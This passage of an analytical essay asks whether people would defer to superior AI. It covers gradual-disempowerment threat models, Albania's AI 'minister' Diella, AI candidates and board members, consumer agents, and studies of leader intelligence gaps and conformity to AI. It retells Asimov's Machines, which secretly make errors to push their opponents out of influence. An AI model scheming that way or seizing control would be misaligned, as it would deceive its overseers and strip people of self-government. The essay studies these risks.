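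Some evidence suggests that people can lose skills within months of starting to use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients.

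### Asimov's Machines and Kaczynski's warning

In Isaac Asimov's story *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), four giant computers called the Machines manage the world's economy. Officially they only advise, and executives are free to ignore them. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, is worried about small errors, including a surplus of steel and delays to a Mexican canal, and suspects that members of an anti-machine society are disobeying the Machines on purpose. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, works out that the Machines expect this disobedience and allow for it in their next calculation. They make the errors deliberately, to ease their opponents out of positions of influence. When Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers, "It never had any, really," because economic and social forces that nobody understood had always been in charge.

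The Machines are officially at the lowest level of delegation, because executives can reject any instruction. In practice they are at the highest, because rejecting an instruction changes nothing. But Calvin's answer overlooks how people can respond to events they don't control. Nobody controlled the Great Depression, but voters who had lived through it elected governments that introduced pensions and unemployment insurance.

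Asimov's Machines keep power partly by scheming, but the best-known later statement of the idea involves no scheming. The computer scientist Bill Joy quoted it in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay in Wired, after finding the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy was dismayed to learn that it had been written by Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. He considered Kaczynski criminally insane but thought the argument needed an answer.

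Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more of their decisions "simply because machine-made decisions will bring better results", in the words that Slashdot's *A.I. and the Future* reprinted in July 2001. He did not expect people to choose to hand over power, or machines to seize it. In time, the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for people to make. The machines would then be in control, because people would depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Minsky had made much the same point to Life magazine in 1970.

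Readers of Slashdot, a technology news site, argued over the passage. One said that planes already navigated largely by themselves, and that once they could also avoid each other and land automatically, the pilot would be an emergency backup who probably couldn't do much in an emergency. The machines would have taken over flying without intending to. Another reader pointed out that traffic lights had replaced police officers at junctions, and that when the lights fail, the officers come back and people manage.

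Both had a point. A city can do without its traffic lights for an afternoon because it still employs police officers who can direct cars. It would find it much harder to do without its payment systems, since few shops could quickly go back to paper ledgers. Airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit a quarter of a century later, because regulators insist on it and passengers like it. Automation has taken over much of the flying, but people decided to keep the pilots and still pay for them. Drift is therefore easier to resist where someone has a duty to maintain the human skill.

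The physicist Garrett Lisi applied the idea to companies in *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, a short 2015 essay for the website Edge. He wrote that boards of directors are "in the habit of delegating power", so they would give computers more of it as computers got better at running companies, until machines ran the world. Lisi was cheerful about this because companies have to obey the law and please their customers, and he thought machines would do both well, "at least for a while". He was much more afraid of a government run by a superintelligence, because governments write their own laws and some of them torture people.

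Boards do delegate a great deal, but they can also dismiss and replace a chief executive quickly. Lisi's forecast requires them to lose that power, or at least to stop using it, and he didn't explain how this would happen. His distinction between companies and governments also looks weak, since a rich enough company can try to change the laws it has to obey.

### Losing influence while growing richer

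Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain much more fully how a whole society could drift in this way. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and, less obviously, because these systems can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If machines did the work and the government got its revenue from taxing AI companies, citizens could still vote, but the government would have less reason to serve their interests.

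Oil-rich countries offer a rough precedent. Several Gulf monarchies fund themselves without taxing their citizens' incomes, and none of them lets voters choose the ruler. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that democratic institutions can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens, which helped to create them, at least for some decades and in a country where most people still work.

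Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push people to delegate. A firm that made a manager approve every decision would lose business to a faster rival that didn't. Firms can also copy an AI as often as they can pay for computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Skills would start to shrink before the machines were ready, which the researchers call anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects AI to do most translation in ten years will train for something else, and the resulting shortage of translators gives publishers another reason to use AI.

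The early stages might be pleasant, with people getting richer while their share of influence falls. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and compare it to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now reach wider audiences than ever although their cultures are marginal in the states where they live. Rising incomes would make the loss of influence hard to notice and easy to accept. In the worst case, absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy.

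People could try to stop this by passing laws to protect human work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that profit from replacing workers would use the profits to influence both those laws and public opinion. This is plausible, but competition presses much harder on some institutions than on others. A supermarket that orders its stock badly can go bankrupt within a year, but a country won't go bankrupt because its ministers insist on reading their own briefings. Its army might still face real pressure if an enemy's weapons reacted faster than its officers could. Authority should therefore pass to AI in warehouses and on trading floors long before it does in parliaments.

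*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms and governments still needed people for a third of their work, those people would keep some leverage, and the drift of authority to AI might stop partway. As of 2026, progress shows little sign of stalling.

### Software that people already own

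People have owned software far better than themselves for decades and still seem to be in charge. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* gives this as the key counterargument to the drift view. A spreadsheet adds up figures better than any accountant, and a route planner makes thousands of small decisions during a trip, but the accountant and the driver still get what they wanted. On this view, a superior machine is like a good lawyer, who gives her client more power by making many decisions that he couldn't make himself.

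Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do and how to interpret the answer. AI can increasingly do that too. If it becomes better than people at nearly all mental work, people will have no neighbouring task to move to, and the history of calculators and looms will be a poor guide.

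The reply is strong, but it rests on a prediction about how much AI will take over. The objection has a further problem. It describes software that acts "in the process of carrying out" people's will, but an owner has to be able to tell whether the software is doing so. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagined an eight-year-old inheriting a trillion-dollar company with no adult to look after his interests. He has to hire someone to run it, but neither interviews nor trial periods will reliably tell him which candidates are honest, so it would be odd to say that he was in charge of the company he owned.

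Software has also disempowered some people already, even when it was faulty. Between 1999 and 2015 the British Post Office relied on an accounting system called Horizon, which wrongly reported that money was missing from local branches. Prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, brought cases against more than 900 people who ran or worked in these branches, largely on evidence from Horizon. Courts presumed that the computer was working properly. Horizon didn't take any power from the Post Office's executives, but branch managers had no effective way to dispute its figures. So even if software hasn't disempowered its owners, that may not reassure everyone else.

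### Albania's minister

Diella, Albania's AI "minister", has a grander title than any other AI in government. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's public services website. That September, Prime Minister Rama presented it to parliament as a minister that would help clean up public procurement. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). A person was responsible for Diella from the start, since the decree that appointed Rama as prime minister also gave him direct responsibility for it, as Tirana Times reported.

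Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. They objected that a machine can't take responsibility for its choices, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, but they got much of what they wanted in its reasoning. The judges wrote that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, in a statement that appears in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). In the full decision, which it published a month later, the court called Diella an instrument for processing procurement data and denied that it is a minister in the legal sense. Two judges dissented and wanted to strike the provisions down, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon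 kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

For its first year, Diella was mostly publicity. In August 2026 IntelliNews reported that it would "eventually" help to evaluate tenders, and that the government had yet to explain fully how. Charter97 cites a December 2025 analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations that credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, which is hard to reconcile with a role that hadn't properly begun. Rama was still promoting Diella in September 2026, when he spoke about it at the United Nations General Assembly, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported.

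The procurement system that Rama launched in November could change this. He has promised that "a very high percentage of the process" will not involve humans, according to Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*. A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026). Humans are still supposed to make the decisions. But if software does all the work that leads up to a decision, the official who signs may have little reason to disagree and no time to look for one. The court's ruling on who legally holds the power can't ensure that the official reads the file.

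Much of the public anger has been about the people behind Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built it of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. The investigation was still open in August, and Diella's development wasn't among the suspect tenders. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, has also gone to court. According to DW, she says she agreed to let her likeness be used for a chatbot for a year, and nobody told her it would be used for a minister. The government denies misusing her likeness.

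### AI candidates and AI directors

Voters have had a few chances to choose a machine, or at least a person who promised to obey one.

| Election | What the AI would have decided | Who would have held office | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama, Tokyo, 2018 | City policy, from an analysis of local data | Michihito Matsuda | About 4,000 (9%), last of three |
| UK Parliament, Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | Policies drawn from conversations with voters, for a panel of local people to approve | Steve Endacott, a businessman, who stood as "AI Steve" | 179 (0.3%) |
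| Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 primary | Everything, through a chatbot called VIC | Victor Miller, a library worker | 327 (3%) |

In each case, a human would have held the legal power and could have broken the promise the day after the election. The campaigns were largely publicity, and all three candidates lost, so no decisions passed to an AI. The results are weak evidence of how people would treat a superior machine, because VIC ran on ChatGPT, which in 2024 was plainly not better than a competent mayor, and because unknown candidates with a gimmick usually do badly. At most, the results show that novelty alone doesn't win many votes.

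Company boards have been more welcoming, perhaps because they give up so little by seating an AI. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced the appointment of a program called VITAL to its board. The law didn't recognise VITAL as a director, and the firm's managing partner later said that the partners treated it as an observer. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi made an AI called Aiden Insight a non-voting board observer in 2024. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave its system SKAI a vote in 2025, though the human directors can outvote it. The press was curious about the appointments, and there was little protest.

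Most of this is publicity too, with one partial exception. The partners at Deep Knowledge Ventures reportedly agreed not to invest in any company unless VITAL's analysis supported it. That rule gave the program something close to a veto, and would have done so without the board seat.

Lisi predicted that boards would hand over power, and they can do that without appointing anyone. Many American landlords set rents using software from RealPage, which recommends a price for each flat. The landlord has the final say, but the software had a setting that accepted recommendations automatically. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that the software helped landlords keep rents high by pooling their private data. Nobody had given the software a title or a board seat, but it affected what a great many tenants paid, and few of them can have known it existed until reporters and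 lawyers started asking about it.

### Agents that spend their users' money

The personal agents that technology companies launched in 2026 shift decisions from people to AI on a larger scale. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through a user's connected accounts without waiting for a request. OpenAI released them to its higher-paying customers in September and to anyone paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

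For now, the user has a real veto over her agent, since she can disconnect her accounts whenever she likes. If it orders the wrong printer ink, she can return the ink and tell the agent to ask next time. But she can veto only what she notices, and if she lets the agent answer her email for a year, she may not know which invitations it has declined. The friends who invited her also never agreed to deal with a machine.

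Having an account doesn't prove that someone relies on Muse, and many of those 10 million people may have used it once and forgotten about it. Buying printer ink is also a much smaller responsibility than running Cheyenne. Still, the contrast with Miller's 327 votes is suggestive. Few people agreed when openly asked to put an AI in charge of a city, but within weeks millions had tried one that would deal with their inbox, without having to consider whether they were giving up authority.

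### Rule without admiration or consent

If authority passes to machines by habit, the argument from hierarchy and status may be true and still make no difference. The planners in the county didn't look up to their program. Low status may even help a machine gain power, because people guard their authority against rivals. A committee that would argue for months over promoting Anna will approve a software update without discussion. People who think of machines as extra limbs, as Butler once did, have no reason to guard against them. A wide gap in ability would still matter, but for the machine's usefulness rather than its status, and a cheap machine of average ability might spread just as fast.

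Drift is an equal problem for the refusal version of the usefulness objection, because people need an occasion to reject a ruler. A planner could vote against AI government at every election and still approve the program's suggestions at 4:45 on a Friday because checking them properly would take until seven. The harm version still holds, and drift may even strengthen it, because the decay Mill feared would happen without a despot whom people could blame.

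When authority passes by habit, people are more likely to acquiesce to it than to accept it. Nobody in the county ever approved the program, and by the time residents objected, the council had no good alternative. It is also hard to say what gives the machine a right to rule, because no one can point to a time when anybody granted it that right.

Sometimes, though, a visible failure leads people to ask whether they should accept an authority they had been following by habit. In August 2020, after the pandemic had forced schools in England to cancel exams, the exam regulator used an algorithm to set A-level grades. It lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Students marched in London with placards insulting the algorithm, and the government abandoned it four days after publishing the results. Ministers could give way that fast because they already had the teachers' grades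 on file to use instead.

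## Does a wider gap in ability make people readier to follow?

The students who marched against England's exam algorithm knew it had lowered their grades and were able to object. According to the hierarchy-and-status argument, people in their position should object less the more an authority surpasses them in ability. The protests didn't test this claim, because few people believed the algorithm could judge pupils better than their teachers did. Psychologists have come closer to testing it by studying managers who are more intelligent than their staff, and by asking people how they would feel if a machine advised them, gave them orders or made them redundant.

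### How far above the group a leader should be

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton built four mathematical models of how a person's intelligence should affect his influence over a group. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) tested them on managers in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* The models use IQ scores, which average 100 across the population. Simonton assumed a standard deviation of 16 points, which means that about two-thirds of people score between 84 and 116.

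In the simplest model, people follow anyone who is better than they are at solving problems. A person with an IQ of 100 is ahead of half the population, one with 116 is ahead of 84%, and one with 132 is ahead of 98%. Each extra 16 points wins over fewer people than the last, and beyond about 120 more intelligence adds almost no influence. It never reduces influence, though, so a machine that outclassed everyone would have as much as anyone can have. This seems to support the hierarchy-and-status argument, but influence in this model depends on how many people the leader surpasses, not on how far, so a machine slightly cleverer than the cleverest human would have as much influence as a far cleverer one.

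Simonton then assumed that people follow only leaders they can understand, and that they can't understand anyone more than about 16 IQ points above them. Someone with an IQ of 132 can influence only those between 116 and 132, who make up 14% of the population. Someone at 108 can influence everyone between 92 and 108, or 38%. No other 16-point band contains more people, so influence peaks at 108, only slightly above average.

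Simonton's next model adds rivals, since anyone cleverer than the leader can find fault with his proposals. It subtracts the share of people who are cleverer than the leader from the share who are less clever but can understand him. If z is the leader's distance above the average in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of people who score lower, the result is 2Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − 1. This is highest when z is 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2, which gives an IQ of 119.

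| Leader's IQ | Less clever people who can understand the leader | Cleverer people who can criticise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16% |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7% |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19% |
| 140 | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| 164 | 0.1% | almost none | 0.1% |

Simonton's last model allows for differences in average IQ between groups, such as a street gang and a national parliament, by using the leader's distance from the group's own average. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his publications, Simonton puts the best distance at between 8 and 20 points, depending on the version of the model. It is smaller in groups that mainly want emotional support and good company than in groups that mainly want to get a job done.

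### What happened with real managers

Antonakis and colleagues gave a twelve-minute intelligence test to middle managers, most of them from multinational companies in fields such as insurance, food and banking. They compared the scores with anonymous ratings of each manager's leadership from about eight people, mostly subordinates but also colleagues and a boss. Personnel departments supplied the raters' names so that managers couldn't choose their friends. The study included 379 managers, but the main results come from the 171 with complete data.

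A standard deviation on their scale is 15 points, so the best distance, 1.2 standard deviations, is 18 points. They estimated that the managers' subordinates averaged about 106 and predicted that ratings would peak at 124. Ratings actually peaked at about 120, and chance could explain the difference. Ratings rose steeply with managers' intelligence up to that level, then levelled off and fell. This pattern held for eight of the ten kinds of good leadership studied, including inspiring people and helping them to reach their goals, even after the researchers allowed for personality, age, sex, company and country. They had also expected subordinates to report more bad leadership, such as avoiding decisions, from very clever managers, but they found no such pattern.

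Antonakis and colleagues suggest that very clever leaders talk in a complicated way, offer solutions that are hard to understand, and seem too cerebral to be part of the group. The study didn't test which of these explanations is right.

The results support one of the two claims that the hierarchy-and-status argument depends on. People preferred leaders cleverer than themselves, with a gap large enough to put the leader ahead of more than eight in ten of the group. But a far superior machine would benefit only if people kept preferring a wider gap to a narrower one, and with these managers a wider gap stopped helping at roughly 14 points.

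Suppose the county's ten road planners have an average IQ of 110. The predicted best leader for them would score 18 points higher, at 128. If Anna scores 116, she is 12 points below that optimum, and if the renowned engineer scores 128, she matches it. A theoretical physicist who scores 150 would be 22 points above it. The curve that Antonakis and colleagues fitted is symmetrical, so the planners should rate him no higher than someone who scores 106, which is below the team's own average.

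### Stretching the curve to a machine

The curve can't be used to predict how the planners would rate a superintelligent machine. It would put the machine below any human alive, but only by extending far beyond the data. The cleverest manager in the study had an IQ of about 146, and if the scores followed the usual bell shape, only about ten of the 171 were above 128. The researchers also chose a type of curve that has to fall as steeply as it rose. The evidence that ratings stop rising at an IQ of around 120 is therefore much better than the evidence about what happens after that. IQ also means little for a machine that is ahead of everybody, because it measures a person's place among other people.

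Simonton's reasoning is easier to extend to machines than his curve is. A far superior machine would have no critics cleverer than itself, but if people can't understand anyone more than 16 points above them, it would have no followers either. In the table, the leader's advantage shrinks towards zero at very high scores but doesn't become negative. So people would ignore the machine rather than rebel against it, much as most of us ignore research in pure mathematics.

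Simonton assumed that leaders can't get round the limit on comprehension by talking more simply, because they would seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. That is a problem for a minister who has to give one speech to a whole country. But an AI could explain a pension reform one way to a retired bus driver and another way to an actuary, in private conversations that they wouldn't compare. If everyone then felt they understood, the limit would disappear and the simplest model would apply again. So under Simonton's theory, a superhuman machine would have either no influence or the maximum, depending on how well it explained itself. Good explanations wouldn't solve the problem that very clever leaders don't seem to belong to the group, and a machine would be very unlike the other members of a team of road planners.

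Subordinates' ratings are also a poor guide to how well a leader performs. Antonakis and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.55, strong by the standards of psychology, between estimates of American presidents' intelligence and historians' ratings of their performance. Voters seem to value intelligence less, since the most intelligent presidents won by the narrowest margins. The psychologist Cecil Gibb concluded in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". If he was right, voters could reject a machine even if it would govern better than any human.

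However, historians' ratings are opinions too. In a 1986 experiment, Simonton gave students a few facts about presidents, such as how long they served, whether there was a scandal, and how intelligent they were. The students didn't know which presidents they were rating, but their ratings were much the same as the historians'. Perhaps historians partly infer a president's greatness from his intelligence.

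In an article from the University of Lausanne, Antonakis said that a very high IQ would be less of a problem in strategic jobs, where people judge a leader mainly on whether he meets his targets. On that view, people might be happy for a machine to set interest rates but less happy for it to visit a town after a flood.

### Titles and reputations

Antonakis and colleagues measured ability, but the hierarchy-and-status argument is about status. Followers can respond only to the ability they notice. *Are leaders smarter or do they just seem that way?*, a study of 347 business students, suggests that clever students come to lead small groups because the others see them as intellectually competent.

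Suen, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Regional Brain Changes Occurring during Disobedience to "Experts" in Financial Decision-Making*, separated status from ability completely. They had people play an investment game for real money in a brain scanner, and analysed 42 players' results. Some players believed the advice on the screen came from a financial expert with more than twenty years' experience. Others believed it came from the casually dressed student running the study. Both groups got identical advice, which was always right at the start of the game and always wrong by the end.

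Players followed the supposed expert's advice 30.4% of the time and the student's 27.4% of the time. Higher status made people readier to follow, even though the advice was getting worse. But the difference was only three percentage points, and players in both groups said they relied mainly on their own strategies.

Status can also depend on how a leader got the job. Simonton found that American vice-presidents who inherited the presidency performed worse than elected presidents. Their backgrounds didn't explain the difference, and he concluded that other people in power didn't regard the former vice-presidents' authority as legitimate. Even a very able machine might have the same difficulty with a parliament if it came to power without an election.

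### Forager bands and would-be chiefs

Members of a small band of foragers can get rid of a leader, whereas office workers can give their manager a bad rating but usually can't remove him. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm made the foragers' power to remove leaders the centre of his theory of equality. According to a review of his book in American Scientist, he argued that egalitarian societies stay that way because ordinary members act together, aggressively and vigilantly, to keep would-be rulers in check. Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because the many dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. In a passage reprinted in the P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*, he traced egalitarian behaviour to "dislike of being dominated", which small communities turn into something like a social policy.

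Ronay (2025), in *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders*, lists the ways groups resist such leaders, including criticism, ridicule, disobedience, desertion, removal and even assassination. He also offers an economic explanation for why some societies stay equal. The Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania, share food as insurance against failed hunts and have to carry whatever they own when they move camp, so a bully has little to gain. Among the Yanomamö of Brazil and Venezuela, who grow crops and hunt, the best game is concentrated at bends in the rivers, where a strong man can seize and hold it, so he has more to gain from dominance.

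If Ronay is right, foragers' equality depends on having nothing worth monopolising as well as on their dislike of bosses. The same dislike might not be enough to protect us from machine rule, because a machine that ran the power stations, the banks and the food supply would control far more than anyone could by holding a river bend.

Boehm's evidence clearly counts against the idea that people accept dominance. It is harder to say whether it also counts against the idea that they defer to prestige, because the bands didn't object to talent itself. According to a summary of Boehm's book from SIUE, a university in Illinois, egalitarian societies recognise differences in skill but minimise them in politics, sometimes through elaborate rules for sharing meat and through self-mockery. The anthropologist Richard Lee described this among foragers in the Kalahari, who expected a successful hunter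 to belittle his own kill. They told Lee that a young man who killed a lot of meat would otherwise start to think of himself as a chief and everyone else as his servants.

So the hunter could keep his prestige as a hunter, but foragers watched for any attempt to turn it into a right to give orders, and blocked it. This is a problem for the hierarchy-and-status argument, which depends on people letting a machine turn admiration for its science or medicine into political authority. By the foragers' standard, a machine could advise people on how to find food but couldn't decide how they share it.

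The bands' resistance worked because several ordinary people together are stronger than the best hunter, and because he is vulnerable while he sleeps. Ridicule and desertion would not work against a superintelligence that controlled the economy. Its subjects might acquiesce for that reason alone.

However, groups don't always resist dominant leaders. Ronay cites research in which people became more willing to support them during conflicts between groups and in times of economic uncertainty. Experiments that prompted people to think about terrorist attacks or civil conflict had a similar effect.

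### Losing a job to a robot

If people feel less rivalry towards those far above them, as Hume and Festinger thought, losing to a machine should hurt less than losing to a colleague. In 2019, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni tested something close to this in eleven studies with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America (Technical University of Munich, *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people*, 2019). They asked people to imagine a company replacing its staff with either new employees or robots. The researchers randomly chose who would imagine this happening to other people and who would imagine losing their own job (Boston University, *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot*, 2019).

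*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of people preferred human replacements when the jobs belonged to others, but only 40% did when the jobs were their own. Big Think gives the second figure as 37%, but by either account most people would rather lose their job to a robot. In a further study, people also reported less sadness, anger and frustration at the thought of losing their own job to a robot than to another person. The researchers found similar effects among people who had recently become unemployed.

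They explained the results by suggesting that people compare themselves less with machines than with other people, so losing to a machine does less damage to their self-worth. A cashier replaced by a faster cashier may wonder what was wrong with her, but one replaced by a self-checkout probably won't. People saw machines as a greater threat to their long-term prospects of finding work, but when they imagined losing their own job, the blow to their self-worth mattered more to them.

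This fits the envy part of the hierarchy-and-status argument, and it suggests that the planners might resent the county's machine less than they resent Anna. But it is weak evidence about the size of the gap, because Granulo and colleagues compared robots with humans, not brilliant robots with mediocre ones. People may feel less threatened by any machine, even one only just good enough to replace them. In one variation, people imagined losing their job to an employee who relied on technology such as AI, and they again felt less threatened. If the winner's advantage comes from a machine, that may be enough to keep people from seeing the loss as a reflection on their own talent.

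The studies also tested who people would rather lose to, not whom they would obey. A worker who loses his job to a robot doesn't have to take orders from it. Fuchs did think that trade unions might resist automation less than outsourcing. If so, machines might take over a workplace more easily than foreign workers would, but because the staff minded less, not because they admired the machines.

Newer research suggests that machines can also hurt people's pride. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* (2026) identifies the fear that AI will replace one's occupation as an important threat to people's identity. This is consistent with Granulo and colleagues, who found only that a robot was less threatening than a human rival. It may also matter whether a machine takes one person's job or makes a whole profession unnecessary. A translator who loses a contract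 to software is still a translator, but she may feel differently if nobody hires translators any more.

*Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* (2026), about journalism and communication students, challenges this more directly. It argues that people are especially likely to feel inadequate beside a superior performer when the ability matters to them and the gap looks hard to close, whereas Festinger expected people to stop comparing themselves when the gap was wide. Both could be right about different people. A student who has borrowed money to train as a journalist can't dismiss the comparison with a better AI writer as easily as someone who writes the occasional birthday poem can.

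### Capable robots and the wish for a pecking order

In *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy* (2026), Liying Xu and colleagues reported three experiments on whether robots change how people feel about hierarchy in general. The 1,128 participants were all Chinese, according to Dolan (2026) in *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort*. The researchers started from compensatory control theory, which holds that people who feel they are losing control of their lives look for order elsewhere. A strict hierarchy can provide that order because everyone in it knows who decides what.

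In the first experiment, 270 people read an article that either warned that robots would take human jobs or dismissed robots as a fad. Those who read the warning felt less in control of their lives, and people who felt less in control preferred strict hierarchies more strongly.

The second experiment tested whether the loss of control was the cause. After reading one of the articles, some of the 400 participants wrote about a time when they had been in control, while the rest described an ordinary routine. The warning about robots increased the preference for hierarchy only among those who wrote about their routine. This is better evidence than the first experiment's, because the researchers changed people's sense of control instead of only measuring it.

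In the third experiment, 458 participants watched videos of robots either moving boxes, opening doors and holding conversations, or struggling with the same tasks. They also read an essay that described society either as orderly, with good laws for dealing with AI, or as disordered and unprepared. Among those who read about a disordered society, participants who saw the capable robots preferred hierarchy more strongly than those who saw the struggling ones. The robots' ability made no significant difference among those who read about an orderly society.

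The robots made people want a clearer ranking among humans, and the last experiment asked about hierarchy at work. This doesn't show that people want robots to rule them. A human boss or politician who promised to restore order would be most likely to benefit, which matches Ronay's observation that people turn to dominant leaders in uncertain times. If more capable machines have the same effect in politics, they may create support for human alternatives to rule by AI.

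The result could still help a machine government indirectly. If an AI administration provided the structure that appealed to people in Friesen's experiments, the robots might no longer push them towards a human strongman. But the experiments didn't offer participants a robot government, so we don't know whether they would have found one reassuring or even more frightening.

Feng Yu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that Chinese culture is relatively accepting of unequal hierarchies, so Western participants might react differently. He also acknowledged that people may have confused robots with AI in general. That difference matters for government because a machine that ran a country would be more likely to threaten people's judgement than their physical strength.

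### Robots as bosses

Researchers have also put people under a robot's direction. In *Robot leadership*, Cichor, Hubner-Benz and colleagues (2023) programmed Pepper, a robot with a roughly human upper body, to present itself as the head of marketing at a company that sold products for growing plants. Pepper gave people a three-minute talk and set them to work on a marketing strategy. In one version, it spoke about its vision and its confidence in the team, and raised its hands enthusiastically. In the other, it set specific goals, promised rewards and warned that it would not tolerate mistakes.

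The researchers interviewed eight people at a university and held a discussion with 21 current or future company leaders, who surely knew more about business than the robot, Pepper. People's reactions depended on which version of the robot they had met and what they already believed about robots. Many quickly imagined either a utopia or a dystopia, but their views became more nuanced as they thought longer. With 29 participants and no measure of obedience, the study can't show how many people would accept a robot boss. But the differences it found had to do with how the robot behaved, and no version of the robot was cleverer than another.

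Cichor and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who had worked with a robot for some time preferred its leadership to a human's if they thought it made the work more efficient. This is the best evidence here that people can accept direction from a machine, but they preferred the robot for practical reasons, not because of its rank.

A machine's appearance can change its perceived rank, at least a little. Stein, Cimander and Appel, in *Power-posing robots*, showed 204 people photographs of NAO, a small humanoid robot. In some pictures it stood with its hands on its hips or sat with its hands behind its head, and in others it lowered its head and held its arms in front of its body. On a seven-point scale, people rated the robot 3.1 for dominance and 4.2 for competence in the confident poses, compared with 2.0 and 3.3 in the timid ones. They didn't find the robot significantly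 more threatening in the confident poses. Making it look as tall as an adult instead of 55 centimetres tall made no difference.

People rated the robot as more competent when only its pose changed, so Good's joke about "status-acquiring boxes" was close to the truth. But even in the confident pose, the robot scored below the middle of the dominance scale. Stein and colleagues also caution that photographs may not show how people would feel beside a real robot of that size.

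### Moving towards the machine's opinion

Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) make the most direct comparison between human and machine influence in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*. They asked 354 adults in South Korea to make eight judgements, such as how many blue shapes were in a picture or whether a person in a photograph looked cautious or flexible. After each answer, participants saw four opinions and could revise their own. The opinions were the same for everyone, but half the participants saw them under ordinary Korean names and half under the names and logos of well-known AI services.

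Lee and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the average of the four opinions. They took the distance between a participant's first answer and that average, subtracted the distance that remained after the revision, and divided the result by the sum of the two distances. If someone first answered 8, saw opinions averaging 4 and changed her answer to 6, her score would be (4 − 2) / (4 + 2), or about 0.33. A score of 1 would mean she had moved all the way to the average, and 0 that she had moved no closer.

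People moved further towards AI opinions than towards human ones, but only by about 0.05 on this measure. Since the labels were the only difference between the two groups, some of the influence may come from status, but it could equally come from a belief that AI is good at counting shapes. The human names belonged to strangers with no stated expertise, so the experiment doesn't show that people would follow an AI over a respected doctor or a finance minister.

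Participants who felt more socially excluded were less influenced by AI, while exclusion made no significant difference to how far they followed humans. Lee and colleagues had expected exclusion to matter more for human opinions, because people often conform to belong. Perhaps agreeing with an AI doesn't make people less lonely. If the same thing happens in politics, citizens who already feel ignored might be the hardest for an AI to win over. But the researchers measured exclusion and didn't cause it, so something else about these people may explain the result.

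Labelling work as AI-made can also make people value it less. Kugler and Aichroth (2026), in *AI is Here to Stay*, cite research in which people preferred feedback written by AI, but only when they thought a human had written it. The feedback was the same either way, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people defer to whatever is best. Kugler and Aichroth argue that followers grant leadership, so an AI can lead only if people accept and trust it.

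### The size of the gap

None of these experiments raised a machine's ability in steps to far beyond any human's and measured at each step whether people would follow it. Lee and colleagues kept the quality of the opinions constant and changed only the labels. Stein and colleagues changed a robot's pose, and Cichor and colleagues changed its manner. Antonakis and colleagues studied differences in ability, but only among people, where the gap between a manager and his team was rarely more than about 40 IQ points.

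Xu and colleagues came closest to testing this with their videos, because one group of robots was plainly more capable than the other. But the capable robots moved boxes, opened doors and chatted, which the viewers could also do.

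## What people say when offered AI decision-makers
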